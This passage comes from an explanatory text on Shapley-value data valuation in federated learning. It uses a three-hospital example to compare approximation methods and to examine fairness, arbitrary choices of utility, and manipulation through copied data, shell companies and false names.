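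Two other features weaken the evidence further. When the clients hold random samples of the same data, their true contributions are nearly equal, so the rankings mostly reflect noise and cannot be expected to correlate. Only the uneven splits are a real test. The other dataset with a fairness score consists of small images, and its "sensitive group" was the 5% of images that Pejo had turned grey. The model's parity score was close to perfect throughout, which left little for the clients to earn credit for.

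Noisy scores also pull correlations towards zero, and Pejo reports that most of his scores had high variance. His results therefore show that the accuracy scores one can compute in practice are poor guides to a client's effect on demographic parity, but they do not establish that a client's effects on accuracy and on demographic parity are unrelated. The example of the narrower gap, with C ahead of A and B, shows that the rankings can differ even without noise.

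### Whether lower values for a group's data are unfair

Naggita and LaChance argue that a buyer who sets prices by data values risks explicitly undervaluing the data of marginalised groups. They consider selectively removing such records ethically, and possibly legally, problematic. A defender of contribution fairness can reply that pay should follow contribution, and that groups need not have equal average values, just as A and C need not receive equal shares.

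If the average is lower because the test set has few members of the group, the valuation has given less weight to benefits for those people, and the hospitals can reverse the result by changing the weights. If the group's records are instead full of errors because its members got worse care, the records may really add less. Paying less for them then satisfies the axioms but penalizes the group for having received worse care.

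Fairness also depends on who deserves the payment. If patients deserve pay because they gave up some privacy or time, both groups may have given up about the same amount, in which case a flat payment per record is fairer than payment by value. If hospitals deserve pay for improving the model, their patients' ethnicity does not affect the hospitals' claim.

Minority data does not always get lower values, because scarcity can raise them. In the accuracy game, C's 1,000 records are worth 5.3 points per thousand, while A's 4,500 are worth 2.5. The hospitals could value the records of all 800 minority patients as one batch by adding up the values of the individual records, as Lee and colleagues propose. That total depends mostly on the number of records, so the average per record is the fairer way to compare groups.

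A lower average is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove unfairness. The hospitals can recompute the values with equal weight on each group in the test set. If the difference disappears, the test set's original weights caused it, and the hospitals should decide openly whether to keep them. If the difference remains, they should check the quality of the records.

### One score or two

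Pejo suggests that future work should combine the separate scores into one reward scheme, and the attraction is obvious, because the hospitals have one sum to divide. Additivity makes the combination easy. If a point of gap narrowing is worth $\lambda$ points of accuracy, each hospital's combined value is its accuracy value plus $\lambda$ times its value for narrowing the gap:

| $\lambda$ | A and B, each | C | Total |
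|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.33 | 5.33 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 12.33 | 9.33 | 34 |
| 1 | 13.33 | 13.33 | 40 |
| 2 | 15.33 | 21.33 | 52 |

C overtakes A and B when $\lambda$ exceeds 1. The axioms do not determine $\lambda$, so publishing only a combined score would hide the choice that decides the ranking. There is good reason to publish both scores separately, even if the payment uses their weighted sum, because readers who want to apply a different weight cannot recover the two scores from the sum.

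A combined score also lets accuracy compensate for harm. A hospital whose data widened the gap could still earn a high reward if the data improved accuracy enough. That may be acceptable for dividing money among hospitals, but the patients for whom the model works less well did not agree to the exchange and get none of the money.

The hospitals can avoid this by setting a limit on the gap before they divide anything. If the limit is 5 points, the model with a gap of 8 points fails, and they have to correct it before any hospital uses it. C's 8 points of credit for narrowing the gap from 20 would still be a reasonable basis for paying C.

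## Computing clients' values in federated learning

The hospitals' Shapley values came from seven models. Computing exact values for $N$ clients requires training $2^N - 1$ separate models, which is 1,023 for 10 clients and 1,048,575 for 20. If each model takes an hour to train, training takes about six weeks for 10 clients and about 120 years for 20.

Three hospitals can therefore compute exact Shapley values and should do so. Larger federations have to approximate them, and most approximations weaken some of the axioms that justify the Shapley value.

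### Reusing the updates from one training run

In each round of ordinary training, the server receives an update from every selected client. It can average any subset of these updates to get the model that subset would have produced in that round. The server must test each resulting model, but the clients do no further work. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) built the federated Shapley value on this idea.

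Let $I_t$ be the clients that the server selects in round $t$, and let $U_t(S)$ be the gain in test score when the server applies only the updates of the clients in $S$. A selected client's value for the round is its Shapley value among the selected clients:

$$s_{t,i} = \frac{1}{|I_t|}\sum_{S \subseteq I_t \setminus \{i\}} \frac{U_t(S \cup \{i\}) - U_t(S)}{\binom{|I_t|-1}{|S|}} .$$

Clients outside $I_t$ get zero for that round, and a client's final value is the sum over all rounds. Suppose the server selects only A and C in one round. A's update alone gains 3 points, C's gains 1, and the two together gain 5. A gets (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 points, C gets (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, and B gets zero.

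The values in each round add up to that round's gain, so over the whole run they add up to the gain of the final model. Wang and colleagues regard the dependence on timing as an advantage, because updates near the end of training usually change the model less. But in their experiments, with 100 clients and 10 selected per round, early rounds brought the largest gains, which inflated the values of clients that the server happened to select early. When clients' data differed, rarely selected clients were more likely to end up with negative values. Dividing each round's values by their overall size made it easier to find clients with wrong labels, but the adjusted values no longer add up to the model's gain and are no longer additive.

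Every round also starts from a model that all the clients have already shaped, so the method doesn't measure what would have happened if C had not joined at all. In practice this may matter little. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, compared round-by-round values with Shapley values computed by training coalitions from scratch. With nine clients and four image datasets, the rank correlations were between 0.966 and 0.996. All nine clients took part in every round, so the comparison does not include the effect of client selection.

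### Identical data, unequal credit

Client selection can have a large effect on clients' values. Suppose two of ten clients hold identical data, and the server randomly selects three clients in each of ten rounds. If each selection earns 1 point, and the server selects one of the two six times and the other three times, their values are 6 and 3. Their selection counts differ by three or more in about a quarter of such runs.

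Fan and colleagues trained a digit-recognition model in this way 50 times. In 65% of the runs, the two identical clients' values differed by more than half the larger value. Their values are equal on average over many runs, but a federation normally trains its model once and pays for that one run. The three hospitals avoid this problem as long as they all take part in every round. If C's computers were offline for half the rounds, C would get no credit for those rounds.

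To fix this, Fan and colleagues propose estimating what the missing clients would have added. They arrange the scores $U_t(S)$ in a matrix with a row for each round and a column for each possible coalition. If three of ten clients are selected, the server can fill in only 8 of the 1,024 entries in a row, including the one for the empty coalition. It can predict the rest if the matrix has low rank, meaning that a few patterns explain nearly all of it.

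In the simplest case, all rows follow one pattern, so they are multiples of each other. Suppose that in round 1, when everyone takes part, A's update alone gains 4 points, B's gains 4 and C's gains 1. In round 2 the server selects only A, whose update gains 2. A's gain has halved, so the missing entries for B and C are also half their round 1 values, 2 and 0.5.

With more patterns, the method gives each round a short list of numbers $w_t$ and each coalition a list $h_S$, and chooses them to minimise

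$$\sum_{\text{observed } (t,S)} \bigl(U_t(S) - w_t \cdot h_S\bigr)^2 + \lambda\bigl(\lVert W\rVert^2 + \lVert H\rVert^2\bigr) ,$$

where $W$ and $H$ collect all the lists and the second term discourages extreme values. Recommender systems use the same technique to predict how viewers would rate films they have not seen. The "completed" federated Shapley value then treats all clients as players in every round, using the predicted scores.

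The server must include every client in at least one round, because it cannot predict anything about a client it has never observed. With three of ten clients per ordinary round, this takes about as much communication as four extra rounds. Fan and colleagues prove that the matrix is approximately low-rank for certain well-behaved loss functions. Neural networks do not meet the conditions, and the evidence for them is experimental.

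"ε-Shapley fairness" relaxes the axioms to allow for prediction errors. It requires that the values of two clients who add the same to every coalition differ by at most $\varepsilon$, that a client who adds nothing gets at most $\varepsilon$, and that additivity fails by at most $\varepsilon$. If the prediction errors for each coalition add up to at most $\delta$ over all rounds, the completed values meet this standard with $\varepsilon = 4\delta/N$. For ten clients and $\delta$ = 1 point, the values of identical clients would differ by at most 0.4 points. However, the guarantee depends on the bound $\delta$, which the server cannot check for coalitions it never observed.

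The relaxed conditions leave out efficiency. The completed values add up to the estimated gain if every client had taken part in every round, which generally differs from the model's actual gain. To divide a fixed sum, the clients would have to rescale the values.

In the experiments, the completed method gave the two identical clients more similar values than the original did on all four datasets. When clients had different amounts of noise in their data, the completed method ranked them almost as well as a calculation with the full matrix did. With 30% of the clients selected per round, the completed method took roughly three times as long as the original.

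### Skipping tests that would change little

Testing the recombined models can also be slow. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *GTG-Shapley*, found that such tests took 98.5% of the valuation time in a federation of ten clients. Their method draws random orders of joining and saves tests in three ways:

- If a round as a whole changes the score by no more than a set threshold, every client gets zero for that round.
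- Within an order, it stops early, as Data Shapley does, and the remaining clients get zero for that order.
- Clients take turns in the first positions, where gains are largest, and chance decides the rest of the order. This avoids samples in which some client always comes last.

When clients held equal shares of similar data, GTG-Shapley was 7.4 times faster than the next fastest method. Liu and colleagues compared its estimates with exact values from full retraining. In four of five set-ups, no client's value was off by more than 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy. The exception was the set-up in which clients held different mixes of digits, and this set-up is the closest to hospital C's position.

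Skipping rounds also removes credit. If each of the last 40 rounds improves accuracy by 0.1 points and the threshold for skipping a round is 0.15, no client gets credit for those 4 points. Clients whose records become useful late in training, after the model has learned the common cases, lose the most.

### How sampling breaks symmetry

Sampling only a few orders can give different values to clients whose Shapley values are equal. A and B both have a Shapley value of 11.33, but if the hospitals sampled only the orders A-B-C and A-C-B, A would get 20 points, B 2 and C 6. Even with 50 random orders, the gap between the estimates for A and B has a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

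Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, replace exact fairness with a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. The user chooses a relative error $\varepsilon_1$, an absolute error $\varepsilon_2$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, three conditions must then hold together. If $\phi_i$ is a client's true value and $\hat\phi_i$ its estimate:

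- A client with a true value of zero gets an estimate within $\varepsilon_2$ of zero.
- Two clients with equal true values get estimates that differ by at most $(\varepsilon_1|\phi_i| + \varepsilon_2) + (\varepsilon_1|\phi_j| + \varepsilon_2)$.
- If one client is always at least as useful as another and sometimes more so, its estimate is not lower by more than the same margin.

Whether a set of estimates qualifies depends on each client's "fidelity score",

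$$f_i = \frac{(|\phi_i| + \varepsilon_2/\varepsilon_1)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)} ,$$

which is high when the estimate varies little relative to its size. If all $n$ clients' estimates come from the same sampled orders and $f$ is the lowest score, the failure probability is at most $n/(\varepsilon_1^2 f)$.

For the hospitals, with $\varepsilon_1$ = 0.1 and $\varepsilon_2$ = 0.1 points, the estimates for A and B may differ by up to 2.5 points. The formula requires about 3,450 sampled orders for a failure probability of 5%, while a direct calculation for these two hospitals gives about 220. The formula's figure is much higher because it assumes almost nothing about how the errors are distributed. In practice, the true values and variances are unknown, so users have to estimate the fidelity scores from the same samples.

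Zhou and colleagues also allocate samples differently, always taking the next one for the client with the lowest fidelity score. C adds either 4 or 6 points in every order, whereas A adds between 2 and 22, so most samples would go to A and B. The estimates then don't add up exactly to the total, whereas they do when every client's estimate uses the same orders.

### Trajectory and hierarchical Shapley values

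Two methods from 2026 measure how well clients' updates match an update that the server computes itself. Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, have the server train the current model briefly on its own validation data in each round. A coalition's score depends on the distance between its average update $\Delta_S$ and the server's update $\Delta_{\text{val}}$:

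$$v(S) = \left(1 + \frac{\lVert \Delta_S - \Delta_{\text{val}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{val}} \rVert^2}\right)^{-1} .$$

The score is 1 for a perfect match, 1/2 for no update, and 1/5 for an update of the same size in the opposite direction. Clients accumulate Shapley values for this score over the rounds. The server sets negative totals to zero and uses the totals as weights in the average.

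In a test with 100 clients, 500 rounds and 10 clients selected per round, 20 clients had deliberately mixed up their labels. The method gave all 20 a final weight of zero, and its shared model was more accurate than those from three other weighting schemes. But many of the 30 honest clients with unusual data also got zero weight. Hospital C could too, if the server's validation data came mostly from majority patients. Clients that the server does not select still get zero for the round, so the unfairness that Fan and colleagues found remains. Kuznetsov and Wang leave fairness guarantees to future work.

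Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Heroes*, aim to protect useful clients with unusual data, such as a hospital with cases of a rare disease. Their hierarchical method has four steps:

1. Compress each client's update to 1,024 or 2,048 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between updates.
2. Sort $N$ clients with similar updates into about $\sqrt{N}$ clusters.
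3. Estimate a Shapley value for each cluster from 50 random orders, using the fall in validation loss as the score.
4. Divide each cluster's value among its members according to how well each update aligns with the server's validation gradient. Clients with zero or negative alignment get nothing.

| Federation | Method | Rank correlation | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 clients, everyday images | All subsets of updates | 1 | 18,500 |
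| | GTG-Shapley | 0.810 | 12.4 |
| | Hierarchical | 0.985 | 0.5 |
| 100 simulated hospitals, chest X-rays | 10,000 sampled orders | 0.990 | 19,200 |
| | GTG-Shapley | 0.782 | 310.5 |
| | Hierarchical | 0.965 | 14.2 |

Exact values can't feasibly be computed for 100 clients, so the X-ray correlations are measured against estimated values. The method also almost perfectly separated ten hospitals with exclusive access to data on a rare condition from the others.

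These are good results for ranking, but the fourth step departs from the Shapley value, which matters if the values are used to set pay. A client's share grows exponentially with its alignment. At the recommended setting, a client whose alignment is 0.25 higher than another's in the same cluster gets 148 times as much. If the two made up a cluster worth 10 points, they would get 9.93 and 0.07. Cheng and colleagues present this as an advantage, but the axioms don't support it.

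They also state that the method satisfies the null player axiom exactly, but they prove only that a client whose update has zero or negative alignment gets nothing. The axiom concerns a client who adds nothing to any coalition. A client whose update only repeats what others have supplied can be well aligned and add nothing, yet still receive something.

When all clients have similar data, the method's correlation with the reference values falls to 0.45 because the clusters become arbitrary. The clients' true values are then nearly equal, so their ranking hardly matters, but the exponential rule could still turn tiny differences in alignment into large differences in pay.

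### Values that shift with the aggregation rule

Servers can combine clients' updates using rules other than a weighted average, for example by adding momentum from earlier rounds or adapting the step size. The choice of rule affects clients' Shapley values, so each client has a reason to argue for the one that gives it the most credit. *FEDRANDOM* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) tries to average out this effect. In each round the server picks one of five rules at random, and the federation repeats the whole training 30 times and averages each client's share of the credit.

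They compared this with a plain average over eight fixed rules in 324 scenarios, which took more than 12,000 training runs. Their method's shares varied less from run to run in 94% of the scenarios. In one set-up, the standard deviation of a client's share fell from 5.7 to 0.5 percentage points. Some of this reduction follows from the design, because runs that each mix five rules resemble one another more than runs that each use a different rule.

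FedRandom's shares were also closer to the "ground truth" in 85% of scenarios, but that ground truth was each client's share of the records. A good score on this measure therefore shows only that a method agrees with record counts, which can be computed without any training. Geimer and colleagues show that their values are more stable, but not that they are closer to the clients' real contributions.

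If the hospitals will use a model trained with federated averaging, Shapley values computed under federated averaging describe that model, while an average over rules that nobody used describes something else. For small federations, 30 training runs are also hard to justify, because exact values need only 7 runs for three clients and 15 for four.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

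All of these methods need each client's update, which secure aggregation hides. Under secure aggregation, the server has only the models from before and after the round. Each client also knows its own update, so it can construct two more models by adding its update to the old model and removing it from the new one.

Leave-one-out needs only these models, but it divides credit poorly. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two alternatives. The first, "Fair-Private", averages what a client adds when it joins last and when it joins first, then rescales the results to match the total. If we treat the hospitals' seven scores as one round, A gets (2 + 20)/2 = 11, B gets 11 and C gets (6 + 4)/2 = 5. Rescaling these from their sum of 27 to the total of 28 gives 11.41, 11.41 and 5.19, very close to the Shapley values of 11.33, 11.33 and 5.33.

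With Fair-Private, each hospital calculates and reports its own score, so it could inflate that score. The second alternative, "Everybody-Else", calculates each client's score from the other clients' reports. To score A, hospital B reports how much A and C achieve without B, and how much A and C add to what B achieves alone. C reports the same quantities for A and B. The hospitals' scores are 9.82 for A, 9.82 for B and 8.35 for C, much more equal than the Shapley values.

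This levelling violates the null player axiom. In an example from Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, three clients share 3 points, and a client that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.75. They accept this to prevent self-assessment. The protection is incomplete because a client can still understate what the others achieve, which lowers their scores and raises its own share of the fixed total.

In their test with nine clients, the two scores had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 with Shapley values from full retraining, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out. The scores become less accurate as federations grow. Their correlations with the round-by-round Shapley values fell from about 0.95 with 6 clients to about 0.86 with 15. Every client also needs a copy of the common test set, which hospitals may be unable to share if it contains real patients' data.

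### Which axioms each method keeps

The entries below take each method's own way of scoring coalitions as given.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated Shapley value | Yes | Only among clients selected together | Yes | Yes |
| Completed version | No | Up to prediction error | Up to prediction error | Up to prediction error |
| GTG-Shapley | Except for skipped gains | Up to sampling error | Yes | Approximate |
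| Trajectory value | For closeness to the server's update, not accuracy | Only among clients selected together, up to sampling error | Yes | Yes |
| Hierarchical value | Approximate | Proved only for identical updates | Claimed, but the proof covers another condition | No |
| FedRandom | Shares add up to 100% | Not proved | Not proved | No |
| Fair-Private | Yes, by rescaling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everybody-Else | Yes, by rescaling | Yes | No | No |

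The word "fair" in a paper's title does not reliably show that the paper tests fairness between clients. Kuznetsov and Wang judge their method by the accuracy of the shared model and by the low weights of clients with corrupted labels. Much of the evidence from Cheng and colleagues also concerns detecting attackers. These abilities are useful, but they concern the quality of the model. A rule that gave nothing to a hospital with useless records and split the 28 points equally among A, B and C would pass any such test, while ignoring every difference between the three honest hospitals. Fan and colleagues look for bad clients too, but they also test symmetry directly.

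### Three checks before using the values

The hospitals can test the values by adding a copy of A's records as a fourth hospital and computing the values again. A and its copy should get the same value, within a margin that the hospitals agree on beforehand. The two should process their records in different random orders, so that their updates differ slightly, as real updates from equivalent data would. Identical updates would be too easy a test for the hierarchical method, which treats them identically. With slightly different updates, an alignment gap of 0.05 would give one of the two 2.7 times the pay of the other.

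One test is to add an empty client, whose value should be exactly zero because it has no records and so no weight in the average. Another is to add a free rider, which claims 1,000 records and returns the model unchanged. Fair-Private gives it a value of zero. Where the server averages over the members of each coalition, the free rider dilutes the others' updates, which can help or hurt. Suppose a model has one parameter, the server's reference update is 1, and an honest client's update is 2.5. On the trajectory score, the honest client alone scores 0.31, the free rider alone scores 0.5, and the two together score 0.94, because their average of 1.25 is close to the reference. Their Shapley values are 0.12 for the honest client and 0.32 for the free rider.

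The hospitals should repeat the whole training with new random seeds, because sampling new orders from the same updates leaves out the randomness of training itself. For three hospitals, five repetitions of the exact calculation take 35 training runs. If A's value varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 0.45. The 6-point difference between A and C is much larger than this error, but a half-point difference between A and B could be noise and should not affect their pay.

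## Testing a valuation for arbitrary choices and manipulation

Repeating the training shows how much the hospitals' data values depend on chance. The values also depend on decisions by whoever computes them and on how the contributors package their data. Either can shift a large part of the credit while the model stays the same.

### One model, many utility functions

The Shapley value needs a score for every coalition, but the hospitals will only use the model trained on all their records. Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that this leaves much of the utility function unspecified. Many utility functions give the final model the same score but give different scores to models nobody will use. The axioms don't help to choose between these functions, because they apply only once someone has fixed the scores.

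An analyst must choose how to score very small coalitions. For example, ordinary least squares regression, a standard way to fit a straight-line formula, has no unique answer when there are fewer records than input variables. With 100 input variables, the analyst has to decide what a coalition of 80 records is worth. They could reasonably switch to a method that copes with little data or give the coalition the same score as no data at all. Diehl and Wilson point out that opendataval, a software package for data valuation, ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default, whatever the dataset, so a user who overlooks this setting makes the choice without knowing it.

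The hospitals' coalitions are larger, but the same choice arises. Their models gained 20 points for A or B alone, 4 for C alone, 22 for A with B, 26 for C with either of them, and 28 for all three. Suppose the analysts decide that a model trained on too few records is unfit for use and scores zero:

| Minimum number of records | Coalitions that now score zero | A and B, each | C |
|---|---|---|---|
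| None | None | 11.33 | 5.33 |
| 2,000 | C | 12.00 | 4.00 |
| 5,000 | A, B, C | 8.67 | 10.67 |
| 6,000 | A, B, C, A with C, B with C | 13.00 | 2.00 |

C's credit ranges from 2 to 10.67 points. Every row adds up to 28, satisfies all four axioms and describes the same final model. A minimum of 6,000 is hard to defend because it discards models that gain 26 points, but a minimum of 5,000 makes sense if doctors would refuse to use a model trained at a single hospital.

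Analysts must also choose a scale for the scores. Squared error and its square root rank any set of models identically but give different Shapley values. The hospitals could replace accuracy with the number of right answers per wrong answer, which is 3.5 at 78% accuracy and 1 at 50%. All seven models would keep their ranks, but C's share of the total would rise from 19% to 26%, because the new scale gives more weight to improvements in models that are already good.

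For models that sort people into classes, the analyst also has to weigh the two types of error. Diehl and Wilson use a score called net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit} = \mathrm{TPR} - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathrm{FPR} ,$$

where $p$ sets the cost of a false positive. At $p = 0.5$, one point of false positive rate cancels one point of true positive rate, and at $p = 0.6$ it cancels 1.5 points. Suppose a hospital's records change a model's true and false positive rates from 80% and 10% to 74% and 5%. The hospital loses one point of credit at $p = 0.5$ and gains 1.5 points at $p = 0.6$.

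### How far the values moved

Diehl and Wilson tested these choices one at a time on five datasets, favoring medical and social data. They varied the minimum coalition size from zero to a tenth of the dataset, compared squared error with its square root, and tried 100 values of $p$ between 0.5 and 0.6. They scaled the payouts so that the average record received one unit, then measured the gap between each record's best and worst payout.

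On a credit dataset, changing the minimum coalition size moved the median record's payout by about 5 units and some records' payouts by up to 15. Of the three choices tested, it also changed Shapley ranks the most. It affected Banzhaf ranks much less, because the Banzhaf value puts little weight on small coalitions. The other two choices changed Banzhaf ranks about as much as Shapley ranks.

Filtering was less sensitive to the specification. If a developer drops the lowest-valued 10% of records, the specification determined whether a record was dropped for between 2% and 5% of all records. So out of 100 records dropped from a set of 1,000, at least half would be dropped under every specification in that test. The payout figures are worst cases, since they compare the best specification for a record with the worst, and they may include some sampling error. Still, the results suggest that data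 values are safer for finding bad records than for setting individual payments.

### How a valuer can favour chosen contributors

A valuer who wants to favour certain contributors can compute the values under several defensible utility functions and publish the version that pays those contributors most. In the hospitals' table, a valuer favouring C would choose a minimum of 5,000 records, and one favouring A and B would choose 6,000. Outsiders would struggle to prove bad faith, because each choice can have a respectable reason.

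Diehl and Wilson show that the search adds little computation to the valuation. For the minimum coalition size, the valuer can sort the marginal contributions by size once and reuse them for every possible minimum. The cost parameter is even easier to exploit. By additivity, a contributor's value for net benefit is its value for the true positive rate minus $p/(1-p)$ times its value for the false positive rate. Two valuations therefore give the result for every $p$, and the most favourable $p$ is always at one end of the permitted range. In their experiments with random groups containing a tenth of the records, a valuer could raise a group's total because gains for some members and losses for others did not cancel out.

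Leave-one-out is harder to manipulate in some ways, because the rule for small coalitions doesn't affect it and changing the scale doesn't change its ranking. But as noted earlier, it leaves most of the hospitals' gain unassigned.

### Fixing the specification in advance

The best protection is to publish the whole specification before anyone trains a model, including the learning algorithm, the score, the test set, the minimum coalition size and the penalty for each error. The valuer then cannot search for a convenient version after seeing the results. The test set needs particular care, because *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) finds that noise in the test data and their coverage of borderline cases can shift Shapley values even when the test and training data come from the same population.

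Publication alone is not enough, because some effects are easy to predict. Everyone knows that C has only 1,000 records, so a valuer could set a minimum of 2,000 in advance and be fairly sure of lowering C's credit. Diehl and Wilson also doubt that transparency is enough if nothing else constrains the choice of utility function, and they suggest agreeing on specifications by consensus or setting standards for particular sectors. In their view, the axioms make an allocation fair only if the people concerned agree on how to score the hypothetical models.

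A valuer can also run the search in good faith and report the lowest and highest value each contributor gets under any reasonable specification. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Heymann and colleagues, 2025) instead shows geometrically how the choice of utility affects the values, by representing each data point as a position in a low-dimensional space where every utility function becomes linear.

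If the hospitals can't agree on one specification, they can average several. By additivity, the average of a hospital's values under different utility functions is its Shapley value for the average of those functions, so all four axioms still hold. Averaging the four rows of the table gives A and B 11.25 points each and C 5.5. The hospitals would still have to agree on which specifications to include.

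### Copying data

Contributors can manipulate a valuation too. In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019) propose a market where sellers supply data and a buyer pays for the resulting gain in accuracy. In one example, two sellers have identical data, so each gets 1/2 of the payment. If one seller offers the same data again under a second name, the market has three interchangeable players and pays each 1/3. The copier then collects 2/3 and the honest seller gets 1/3, although the buyer's model has not improved. With nine names, the copier would collect 9/10.

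Shapley's axioms take the list of players as given. That is fairly safe when players contribute something scarce. For example, a carpenter who joins a workshop under two names can still do only one person's work. But a copy of a dataset is worth as much on its own as the original, so symmetry requires equal pay for both, and efficiency means the extra pay comes out of the other players' shares.

Suppose hospital A registers a copy of its records as a fourth hospital, and the copy adds nothing once A's records are present.

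| | Before the copy | After the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A, under both names | 11.33 | 14.33 |
| B | 11.33 | 8.17 |
| C | 5.33 | 5.50 |

A's entire gain comes out of B's share. If C copied its records instead, its total would fall from 5.33 to 5. A second name gives its owner more chances to join early. This helps A, whose records add 20 points when they come first and only 2 when they come last, but it hurts C, whose records add more when others are already there.

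Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove a general version in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. In games with diminishing returns, where a player never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it, making a copy never lowers a player's total Shapley payoff. Under the Banzhaf value, one copy leaves the copier's total unchanged and further copies reduce it, so A would keep 11.5 points after one copy and drop to about 8.6 after two. Under leave-one-out, A's total would fall to zero after a single copy.

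The Banzhaf value protects a payment scheme less well than this suggests. A's copy lowers B's Banzhaf value from 11.5 to 6.75. If the hospitals divide a fixed sum in proportion to the values, A's share rises from 40% to 48%.

### What a copy-proof value gives up

Agarwal and colleagues make copying unprofitable by reducing the pay for data that resemble other data on sale. They multiply each seller's Shapley value by

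$$\exp\Bigl(-\lambda \sum_{j \neq m} \mathrm{sim}(X_m, X_j)\Bigr) ,$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures the similarity between two sellers' data, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With $\lambda = 1$, the two identical sellers get $1/(2e)$ each, or 18% of the payment. If one makes a copy, its two entries together get $2/(3e^2)$, or 9%, so copying halves its income. A single copy doubles the number of entries, so the penalty has to at least halve the pay for each one. This requires $\lambda$ to be at least ln 2, about 0.69, which is the value they use in their theorem.

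This rule is not efficient, since the two honest sellers together get only 37% of what the buyer paid. Agarwal and colleagues prove that no rule can both pay out everything and resist copying if the market doesn't know who the sellers are. Scaling the payments up to distribute the whole sum would again give the copier 2/3 of it.

The penalty also hurts sellers whose data are similar for innocent reasons. Suppose A's and B's data have a similarity of 0.8, and C's data have a similarity of 0.2 with each of theirs. With $\lambda$ = ln 2, A and B would get 5.67 points each and C 4.04, so 12.6 of the 28 points would stay undistributed. The penalty does not protect the honest seller from sabotage. In the example with two identical sellers, the copier's income falls from 18% to 9% of the payment, while the honest seller's falls from 18% to 4.5%. A copier might accept that loss to drive a competitor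 out of the market.

Asymmetric Data Shapley is another response. It credits the original first, so it requires knowing which version came first. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) tests it on a market where later data are either exact copies or useful transformations of earlier data. Plain Data Shapley rewarded the copies and reduced the original providers' share, which the asymmetric version avoided.

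### Shell companies

A contributor can also gain without copying anything, by splitting its data among companies it secretly owns. Suppose two providers hold 2,000 similar records each, and a model gains 10 points from 1,000 records, 14 from 2,000, and 15 from 3,000 or 4,000. Each provider gets 7.5 points. If one of them splits its records equally between two companies, those companies together get 8.33 points and the other provider gets 6.67.

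Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack. They prove that an owner gains on average by splitting if the benefit of extra data falls at a slowing pace, as it often does in machine learning. The example fits this pattern, since each additional 1,000 records adds 10, then 4, 1 and 0 points.

Their defence, the Faithful Group Shapley Value, gives each batch the sum of its records' Shapley values. Besides Shapley's four axioms, adapted to batches, it satisfies faithfulness, which requires that a batch's value not depend on how other people's data are divided into batches. A short proof shows that only this rule satisfies all five. If every record is its own batch, the four adapted axioms are Shapley's own, so each record gets its Shapley value. If some of the records are then merged into one batch, the other records keep their values by faithfulness, and by efficiency the merged batch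 gets the rest, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values.

The rule scores each provider as if it had already split into single records, so splitting further gains it nothing. In the example, each provider gets 7.5 points however it arranges its companies.

Lee and colleagues tested the rule on an image generator that they had trained on the logos of four brands, with 30 images each. They split the Google images and the Sprite images into sets of 20 and 10, as if two companies owned each brand's images. Under the ordinary Shapley value for batches, the split raised the shares of Google and Sprite so much that both received larger shares than Vodafone for generated Vodafone logos. Under the faithful version, the shares hardly changed. They also valued data from 442 diabetes patients, grouped into batches by seven combinations of sex, age and body mass index. Under the ordinary value,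 each of three age bands was the most valuable in at least one combination, while the faithful value always ranked the youngest first.

There are too many records to compute exact values, but the algorithm estimates a batch's total value directly. The number of models it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of records. When a coalition is too small to train on, the algorithm adds uninformative records, such as real patients with shuffled labels, until the set reaches a minimum size. This is another defensible way to handle small coalitions, and the hospitals would need to write it into their specification.

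The faithful value does not stop copying, because each copied record counts as another player entitled to a share. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates beforehand, and they consider defending against both attacks for general utility functions an open problem.

### What checks on identity and duplicates can do

Burnat and Davidson (2026) prove in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that no mechanism can both pay exact Shapley values to whichever names appear and make false names unprofitable. In their example, two providers' data are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each provider gets 1/2. If one provider splits its data between two names and both parts are needed, each of the three names gets 1/3, and that provider collects 2/3. A fee for registering a name can limit this. The provider gains 1/6 of the total by adding a second name and another 1/12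 by adding a third, so a fee above 1/6 removes the incentive.

Their own method groups identical or nearly identical records into clusters, keeps a representative of each, and computes values for the clusters. In tests on artificial data, providers who submitted copies or near-copies under several names earned 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times with clusters. The method can't detect a provider that divides distinct records among several names, because the records don't look alike. Detecting this requires evidence about the accounts, such as identity checks.

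Checking identities is easier for three hospitals that know one another than for a market of anonymous sellers. The hospitals should still look for duplicates inside each dataset, because duplicates can affect the shared model as well as the payments. If A submitted every record twice and federated averaging counted them all, A's weight in the model would rise from 45% to 62% and C's would fall from 10% to 7%, so the model would fit C's patients even less well.

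### Choosing data by value

Developers often use data values to decide which data to buy or keep, usually by taking the contributors or records with the highest values. This method can do worse than choosing at random. If the budget covered only two of the hospitals, the method would select A and B, which have the highest Shapley values. That pair gains 22 points, while A with C or B with C gains 26. A random pair would gain 24.7 points on average.

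*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) considers someone who knows only the Shapley values and must say which of two sets of data would train the better model. Over all utility functions, the worst-case chance of answering correctly when the first set is at least as good and the worst-case chance when the second is better add up to at most 1, which a coin toss achieves.

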